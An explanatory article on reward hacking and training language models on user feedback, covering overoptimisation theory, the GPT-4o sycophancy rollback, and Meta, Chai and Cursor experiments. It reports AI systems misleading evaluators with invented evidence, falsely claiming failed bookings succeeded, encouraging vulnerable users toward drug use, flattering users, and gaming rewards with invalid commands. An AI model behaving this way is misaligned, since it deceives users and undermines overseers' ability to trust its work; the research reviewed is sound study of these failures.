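*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls the missing information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model. In this example, the hidden context is which group a user belongs to. It could also be how much a reader knows about medicine or why they asked the question. The paper proposes that reward models predict a range of rewards for each output, because a wide range can indicate hidden context.

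Pooling clicks also gives each one equal weight, however much the choice matters to the person. If 60% of users slightly prefer technical language and the other 40% can't understand it, technical answers get 60% of the clicks. A generator trained on those clicks becomes more technical for everyone, including the 40% who can't follow technical language.

The people who click may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 90% of users are happy with an answer, and 1% of the happy users press thumbs-up while 20% of the unhappy users press thumbs-down. About 69% of the clicks are then negative. LMArena explains that Arena reweights its votes to correct for showing some models more often than others, but the reweighting doesn't correct for who visits the site. Midjourney's prize for its most active raters similarly gives more weight to people with time to spare.

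### Tastes that are hard to describe

Choosing is still the easiest way for people to show some of their tastes. Someone can type "a cat in the style of a woodcut" and then point to the woodcut they prefer, even if they can't explain why it pleases them more than another. Hall and Yaman's experiment with bred artworks also suggested that people's ratings capture something an automatic aesthetic score misses.

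According to a book chapter published by Manning, style also matters in its own right, which is why a retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller. On this view, if people voted for Meta's Llama 3 models because the models were more fun to talk to, the votes recorded a real benefit, and correcting for style would hide it.

The argument is stronger for pictures and music than for factual answers. In Sharma and colleagues' data, 23 features with ordinary names predicted people's choices almost as well as a reward model with 52 billion weights. A developer could therefore have written down most of what that reward model learned from the clicks and decided which of those features to reward.

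## Why does strong selection favour outputs that only look good?

Even a developer who decides which features to reward can't list every way an output can look better than it is. Picking the best-looking variant favours all of these ways at once, and stronger selection widens the gap between how good the winner looks and how good it is.

To calculate the size of this gap, suppose that the score a person gives an output is its *value* to them plus an *appearance error*, the amount by which it looks better or worse than it is. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. When the person picks the highest-scoring of four variants, the winner's score averages 1.46. Half of that, 0.73, is value, and the other half is appearance error, because a variant that looks better than it is has a better chance of winning.

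If the errors are spread twice as widely, the winner scores 2.30 on average, of which 0.46 is value and 1.84 is error. This winner looks better to the person but is worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the general rule that the winner's lead splits between value and error in proportion to their variances, the squares of their spreads. Here the variances are 1 and 4, so value makes up a fifth of the lead.

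With the original errors, the best of 100 variants scores 3.55, of which 1.77 is value. Its score exceeds its value by 1.77, compared with 0.73 for the best of four, but it is still the better output. With errors like these, a person always gains by choosing from more variants, though by less than the scores suggest. Stronger selection can make the result worse only if very large errors are more common than in a bell curve, or if looking good comes at the expense of being good.

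### When large errors are common

On a bell curve, an error above 5 is more than 100 times rarer than one above 4. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, large errors are much more common. In the Cauchy distribution, a standard example, an error above 20 is about half as likely as one above 10. The table gives the average value of an output with a given score under each kind of error. Value follows the same bell curve as before.

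| Score | Value with bell-curve errors | Value with Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.1 |

When errors follow a Cauchy distribution, an output that scores 20 is almost always an ordinary output with a huge error. Above a score of about 3, higher-scoring outputs therefore tend to be less valuable.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors in the score, as the required score rises without limit, the average value of the outputs that reach it falls back to that of an unselected output. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

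A KL penalty may not help. Suppose one output in a billion has a reward of a million. If training makes it appear once in 100,000 outputs, the average reward rises by 10, but the KL divergence is less than 0.0001 nats, compared with as much as 0.64 for picking the best of four. The generator has barely changed by this measure, and its outputs are no more valuable than before. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if errors are light-tailed and independent of value, value can instead grow without limit as developers relax the penalty.

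The researchers examined two reward models for text, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights. The rewards of tens of thousands of texts mostly followed a roughly bell-shaped curve. A search for texts with extreme rewards also found little to exploit. The best one was so improbable that a generator producing it 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats from the original, and its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. This evidence is indirect because the tests measured rewards, not errors. The reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of value, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't in practice.

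### The hand and the backflip

An early example of an output that only looked good came from a simulated robot that was learning to grasp an object from people's comparisons of its behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping on a flat screen. Moving a hand into the line of sight is presumably easier than learning to grip. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

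The same method worked well when people could see whether the robot had succeeded. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do one backflip after another with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, from clips one or two seconds long. They could easily recognise a good backflip, even though it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. A simulated robot that appears on screen to turn over and land upright has done so.

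A reward model can also go wrong when every judgement is correct. In another test, Christiano and colleagues used the actual scores of video games instead of a person's judgement, but collected comparisons only at the start of training. The Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. The reward model had captured only part of what makes good play, and the program had reached situations that the early clips didn't cover.

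New comparisons can correct the Pong player, because a judge who sees an endless volley can prefer a clip in which the program scores. They wouldn't have corrected the robot hand, because people who mistook the illusion for a grasp would have kept choosing it, and the reward model would have learned to predict their mistaken choices more accurately.

### Siren worlds

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, who writes about the risks of AI, considered an extreme case of selecting for appearances. He imagined searching every possible future world for the one that people would most approve of after inspecting it. A world is far too complicated to inspect fully, so some worlds would get the highest marks despite containing terrible suffering that the inspection missed. Armstrong called these *siren worlds*. He first imagined an evil AI designing one to fool its inspectors, then pointed out that no designer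 is needed, because a search through every possible world will come across siren worlds anyway.

Good worlds might far outnumber siren worlds, because a siren world needs both an attractive surface and some way of hiding what lies beneath. Armstrong replied that a search for approval has another problem, which he called *marketing worlds*. These need not hide anything evil, but every detail in them serves to impress the inspector. People in a genuinely happy world have no reason to keep announcing that they are happy, but a world where they do so all day might still do better on inspection.

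Armstrong's remedies all limit the search. People could choose at random among the worlds they find acceptable, or inspect a small number and take the best. A thousand random worlds would be very unlikely to include a siren world, but also unlikely to include a good one, so he suggested narrowing the search to worlds that could follow from a few dozen important decisions.

This argument fails if errors follow a bell curve, because a wider search then always finds a better world on average. It holds only if some outputs are far more appealing than their value warrants. Suppose one variant in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 20 to its score. The table shows the winner's average value, with value and ordinary errors distributed as in the first example.

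| Variants searched | No trick | Trick that doesn't affect value | Trick that lowers value by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 | −1.9 |

Someone choosing from four variants will rarely see the trick, but someone choosing from 10,000 will almost certainly see it and will always pick it when it appears. If the trick has no effect on value, searching 10,000 variants gives a worse result than a moderate search, but still a better one than a random pick, which has an average value of 0. Such a wide search does real harm only if the trick lowers value. Later readers of Armstrong's argument made a similar point, that marketing worlds are dangerous only if people must give up some of what they want to get more of what they check for.

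Another objection was that a smaller search doesn't change the ratio of good worlds to siren worlds. Armstrong answered that the ratio matters less than whether the search contains any siren worlds. The table supports him, since 100 variants are enough to include some good ones but usually don't include the trick. But a smaller search works only if good outputs are more common than tricks, and a person choosing can't tell from the screen how common either is.

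### Where true reward turns down

Gao and colleagues measured how strongly one can select for a reward model's score before the results get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of people. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and used most of its choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then selected answers with a small model, or trained a generator on its rewards, and scored the results with the large model, calling that score the "true reward".

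True reward rose at first and then fell, while the small model's reward kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-K: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × ln d).

In both, *a* reflects how much selection helps at first, and *b* reflects how quickly the benefit wears away. Each method has its own values of *a* and *b*.

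With best-of-K, true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would come at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Reaching it would take about 1,400 variants, so someone choosing from four would stay well short of it. With reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

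The researchers chose the form of the first curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 variants, and the curve then predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

Independent bell-curve errors can't produce a downturn, so the downturn must have had another cause. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after the extra length has stopped helping. Branwen's repetitive tunes probably had the same cause.

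Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed or softened the fall in true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A generator with 6 billion weights gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The KL penalty gave no measurable advantage over stopping early, since true reward depended only on how far the generator had moved. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

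These experiments date from October 2022 and used models from the GPT-3 family. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found overoptimisation in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true reward, the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, and a curve of the best-of-K form fitted them about equally well. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

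Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of data affects the curves, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Under their rule, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Once the KL divergence reaches about ln M nats, moving the generator further therefore brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation.

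The rule implies steeply diminishing returns from clicks. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The theory also discounts comparisons unrelated to the prompt, so the useful number may be much smaller than the total. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

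Those experiments used a model with 70 billion weights as the judge, so they have the same limitation as the earlier ones. They measure the gap between a reward model and its judge, assuming the judge is right. If a judge had approved of the robot hand's trick, the trick would have counted as true reward.

### Wrong answers that win approval

Studying the judge's own mistakes requires real people and tasks with known answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 7 billion weights to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. They had people judge the models' outputs before and after RLHF, then checked those judgements against the correct answers.

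For the questions, 35 freelancers saw a passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the code was correct, and they could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements, so they had a better reason to be careful than someone who clicks a thumbs-up in passing.

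| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | Error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on careful judgements of such answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

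People approved of the trained models' work more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people in the first set-up accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. With the reward model trained on Arena votes, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

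The evaluators' comments help explain the change. The trained question-answering models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. The programs were harder to read and made fewer of the common errors that people check for. Some passed every test an evaluator had written but were still wrong.

The programming result is partly due to the experiment's design. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. A program that passed such tests was likely to get past the evaluators too. The design doesn't explain the question-answering results, where the reward models learned from people's judgements in the usual way.

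Time is a more serious limitation. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, but the evaluators had only three minutes. The experiment shows that RLHF can make wrong answers more persuasive to people who can't check them properly. It doesn't show how well the same people would do with an hour per question. The models need not have intended to deceive anyone, since training that favours persuasive answers is enough to produce these results.

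### Users who reward harmful replies

Unlike paid evaluators, who at least try to find the right answer, users may press thumbs-up simply because they are pleased. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) investigated where training on such feedback could lead. The researchers started with an 8-billion-weight Llama model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations, and the researchers used KTO to train the model on the highest- and lowest-rated ones.

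In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give poor feedback to replies that mentioned the error, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. Such harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in the study's scenarios.

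In another scenario, users described a temptation such as drug use and gave better feedback when the assistant encouraged them to give in. Since many real people would object to this, the researchers reduced the share of users who rewarded it to 2%. The assistant still learned to encourage those users, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

The model could distinguish the two groups because each conversation included background about the user. This background implied that the vulnerable users were gullible or depended too heavily on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. A generator's reply depends on the text before it, so training can change the replies to one group without changing the replies to the other. The other 98% of users would disapprove of the harmful replies, but they never see them, so their disapproval doesn't protect the vulnerable users.

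Such behaviour is hard to find by checking conversations at random. If it occurs in 2% of them, a developer who reads 100 has about a 13% chance of finding no cases, and will otherwise probably find only two or three. The manipulative models also often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before training.

The experiment doesn't show how many real users would reward harmful replies, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to do so. Williams and colleagues consider such feedback plausible from certain minorities of users, but not representative in every scenario. They describe one of their four scenarios, in which people asked whether to try something harmful, as unrealistic. The researchers had another language model write the users' descriptions, so the signs of vulnerability may have been clearer than in real conversations. A real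 assistant might need many more examples to learn to tell vulnerable users from others, or might not learn to do so at all.

### When new judgements don't correct the old errors

After the Pong experiment, collecting new judgements during training seems an obvious precaution. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If developers divide the same total distance d into k stages and train a new reward model for each, the final true reward is b × d × ln k higher than with a single reward model. The estimate assumes that every new reward model guides its stage as well as the first one did.

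Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this assumption can fail because the generator produces the data from which the next reward model learns. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of answer, the generator produces more answers of that kind, and they fill the next set of training data. Accurate judgements should bring their reward down, but a reward model that is too simple to represent people's preferences may fix one error only by making another, which the generator then exploits. They call this *alignment collapse*, in which each round of training reinforces the reward model's errors.

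They trace the problem to a term that standard training leaves out of the gradient because it treats the reward model as fixed. But changing the generator also changes its outputs, which changes the next reward model and therefore the generator's future rewards. The omitted term accounts for this indirect effect.

Their correction, *foresighted policy optimisation*, puts a simplified version of the term back. In its simplest form,

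adjusted reward = reward − c × (reward − true value) × sensitivity,

where c sets the strength of the correction, and sensitivity measures how much training the reward model on an output would change that output's own reward. Suppose answer A has a reward of 3 but a true value of 1, while answer B has a reward and a true value of 2.5. With c at 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5, A's adjusted reward is 2 and B's is still 2.5. Standard training would favour A, and corrected training favours B. In effect, the correction takes into account that A's high reward won't last once the reward model has learned from it.

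Developers don't know the true value of an answer, so Gauthier and colleagues also offer a version of the correction that compares the two most recent reward models instead. If an answer's reward has just fallen, the earlier model's reward was probably too high, and the correction lowers the reward further.

In a small simulation with a known best output, standard training first moved towards that output and then drifted away, while corrected training reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences. Using a larger reward model substantially improved standard training, so it may be a simpler remedy than the correction for developers who can afford it.

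The researchers then tried the correction on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote eight answers to a prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward. Some versions were trained with the corrected reward and others with the original. A fixed copy of the same kind of model supplied the preferences. The trained versions then answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and another language model compared their answers.

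| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the judge's preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction using successive reward models, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using the judge's preferences, against the one using successive reward models | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

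The more successful correction used the judge to choose among the eight answers, which standard training didn't do, so some of its advantage may come from that extra information rather than from foresight. The other correction is the one developers could use in practice, but the evidence for it is weak. Gauthier and colleagues report a 2.9% probability that it would win so often by chance, but their test is one-sided, meaning it counts only chance results in the correction's favour. A two-sided test would give about 5.7%.

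The comparisons also don't show that standard training collapsed in the language model, since a version can lose to another and still be better than it was before training. The researchers trained only the last layer of the reward model, which probably made it less able to correct itself than a fully trained one. They present the experiment as a proof of concept.

Both corrections take the judge's preferences as the truth. If people believe the robot hand is holding the object, the illusion counts as a real success. A reward model that gave it a low reward would seem to underrate it, so the correction would raise the reward.

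## What happened when products trained on their users' clicks?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished, because the new version flattered people. Meta, Chai and Cursor have also trained models on their users' behavior, and they have published more numbers than OpenAI has.

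### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for answers that are correct, safe or liked by users. The relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

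The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with other users'. These tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release thought it "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the users' response.

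The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

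Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful, and that one known internally as HH stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees told them that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

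The A/B test was badly suited to catching flattery. It measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and testing. Return visits were a partly separate measure, but people may also come back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

OpenAI said it would now block a release over faults such as sycophancy even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight on hands-on testing, and an optional trial phase for users. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

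### Did the thumbs cause it?

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, had each looked beneficial separately but together may have weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

This could happen if, for example, the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 below a frank one, and three changes each add 0.2 to the flattering answer's score. With any one change, the frank answer still leads by 0.3, and with any two it leads by 0.1. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. A developer who tested each change alone would miss the sycophancy that the three produce together, but could fix it by removing any one of them.

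To measure the effect of the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI would have to compare versions that differ only in that reward. Each of the three changes can be included or left out, so there are eight possible versions. OpenAI says it often tests small adjustments independently before combining them, so it may have some of the results, but neither account reports such a comparison.

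Press reports were more definite. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) said the problem seemed to stem from the thumbs buttons. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that the company's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That may be right, but their article also contains evidence of another cause. The version OpenAI restored, released in late March, was sycophantic too, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said "the last couple of" updates had this fault.

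Earlier versions of the model may also have learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's shorter account describes this feedback as an ordinary part of how the company shapes its models, while the longer one calls the thumbs reward an addition. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Memory is another possible cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI said that it sometimes made the problem worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

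There is still good reason to distrust thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The person who rates an answer also asked the question, and the newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person does both.

### ChatGPT after the rollback

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details of the change. It also said that OpenAI still watched whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, a measure on which HH had done well. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT warned staff about competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

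GPT-5's main model, which replaced GPT-4o as the default, flattered people less by OpenAI's own measurements. The *GPT-5 System Card*, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These figures compare two different models, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from using clicks differently.

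OpenAI later retired GPT-4o. By October 2026 people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over harm they attributed to the model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. On 14 October Arizona's attorney general also sued, accusing OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT extremely compliant in order to keep people on the platform. Two weeks later OpenAI updated GPT-6 to make its answers more concise and less flattering, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* The update mainly affected free users and those on the cheap Go plan.

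### Hearts at Meta

Meta ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to users' approval. Users showed approval in Meta AI, the company's chatbot, by holding a finger on a reply and giving it a heart. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart.

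The researchers chose hearts over thumbs because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis adjusted for how much people had used the chatbot that day, but people who already liked it may have both given more hearts and come back more often.

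Meta trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones users would mark with a heart. It then trained the language model on this reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the resulting versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
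|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | 16% lower | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about one extra heart for every 3,600 replies. The training achieved this by making replies in general more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. This change also affected the vast majority of replies, which get no heart. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

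The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart as they leave. Replies containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as average to have one, whether or not people liked the goodbye itself. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

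Goodbyes were the most embarrassing fault and are easy to spot, but they account for little of the 28% gain in hearts. If they were still twice as likely to earn a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would have increased the number of hearts by only about 2%. The rest must have come from other changes, presumably the warmer tone, so removing the goodbyes would have left most of the effect in place.

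Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and that it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. But it was excellent at predicting hearts: across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from users.

### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai, an app for talking to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, learned mainly from what users did after each reply. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model that predicted whether the user would keep writing and whether they would press a button to request a different reply. At each turn the generator wrote four replies, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. The generator's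 weights stayed the same, so this was best-of-K selection by the reward model.

The paper's summary reports conversations up to 70% longer and over 30% more users retained. It attributes the higher retention to the longer conversations, but the results of a thirty-day test of three reward models do not match that explanation.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
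|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | 23.6% longer | 12.1% more |
| The user doesn't request another reply | 3.6% longer | 24.7% more |
| Both | 16.8% longer | 30.3% more |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased user retention the least. The gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is about twice the combined margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though this is only one test. Users who ask for another reply are complaining directly about the current one, but users may keep writing for reasons other than liking a reply, such as finding it confusing.

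Star ratings worked worse. Users gave the maximum four stars 84% of the time, and picking the replies most likely to earn four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. Picking replies likely to earn at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than seeking perfect ones.

The paper reads like a draft, with an X in place of several figures. More importantly, it treats use of the app as the goal. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may lead to heavy use as much as result from it, but either way heavy use is poor evidence that a chatbot is helping someone.

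### Accepted code at Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing code. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and shows one suggestion at a time, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains on these keypresses in Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

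0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Cursor's training favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The training is online, so Cursor releases each updated model to users and collects their responses for the next update. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If programmers had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70.

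The simplified reward favours suggestions that are likely to be accepted, even if they save little typing. A closing bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.70, while a ten-line function with a 50% chance gets only 0.25. Cursor's actual reward takes the size of a suggestion into account. GitHub had met the same problem with its coding assistant, Copilot. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally designed Copilot to get the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many characters programmers accept and then keep.

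In March 2026 Cursor described similar training for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can reach users every five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Composer also learned to exploit two gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a negative reward by issuing one when it was likely to fail at the task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor began counting invalid commands as failures and changed the reward for edits.

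Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in a live product, because users trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulated test. That is plausible for a model that breaks things, but a user who gets a polite question may not realise that anything is wrong. Jackson and colleagues noticed Composer's excess of questions by monitoring how often it edited code.

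### From the click to the outcome

A programmer who accepts a line of code gets at least part of what they wanted right away, but someone who likes a piece of advice may not find out for months whether it was good. This suggests that training on clicks works better when the click is close to the outcome the user wants.

| Product | What counted as approval | What the user probably wanted | Reported side effects |
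|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepting a suggestion | Working code with less typing | None |
| Chai | Writing again, or not requesting another reply | An enjoyable conversation | None |
| ChatGPT | A thumbs-up | A useful answer or sound advice | Flattery |
| Meta AI | A heart | Anything from a fact to some company | Goodbyes, fewer questions, lower helpfulness |

Cursor Tab and Meta AI fit the idea well, and so does ChatGPT if the thumbs ratings did contribute to its flattery. Chai is harder to place because its users may want different things. Continuing the conversation is about as close to what the user wants as accepting a line of code if they want an entertaining evening, but it may be very far from it if they want to be less lonely, and Chai didn't measure loneliness.

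The last column also depends on what each company looked for. Cursor's figures for Tab count acceptances, so they would not show an increase in code that programmers accept but later have to repair. Meta looks worst partly because its researchers checked helpfulness, tone and follow-up questions and published what they found. The four cases are therefore weak evidence that closeness prevents side effects.

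Using a signal closer to the user's goal isn't enough either. Edits that survive in the code reflect the programmer's goal better than accepted suggestions do, but Composer still learned to earn reward without serving that goal. Those faults were in how Cursor calculated the reward, so engineers could find and correct them. When users prefer the flattering answer, their clicks are recorded correctly and there is no such error to find.

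How quickly users see a bad result probably matters too. A programmer may find a bug within minutes and delete the code, which gives the product's developer a second, better-informed judgement. Someone who opens a cereal café on a chatbot's advice is unlikely to return to the conversation and press thumbs-down if the café fails a year later. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as their models take on longer tasks, but more informative, because users will be judging finished work.

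### What a thumbs-up permits in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may still train on an entire conversation if the user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in it. The only new conversations OpenAI can train on from users who opt out are therefore the ones they chose to rate.

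Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets similar terms for its assistant, Claude. A thumbs click lets Anthropic store the whole conversation for up to five years and use it for research and training. The company first removes the link to the user's identity, and it doesn't combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. OpenAI gives businesses more protection, and by default doesn't train on their data. In Anthropic's commercial products, thumbs feedback can also make a chat available for training, according to the company's *Is my data used for training?*

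These policies cover what the companies may do with a click, but not whether they turn it into a reward or how much weight it gets. It is even less clear how side-by-side picks, where a user chooses the better of two answers, are treated. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode lists these picks among the measures in its A/B tests. But its data policy gives thumbs only as an example of feedback, so users can't tell from the policy whether picking an answer also allows OpenAI to train on the conversation.

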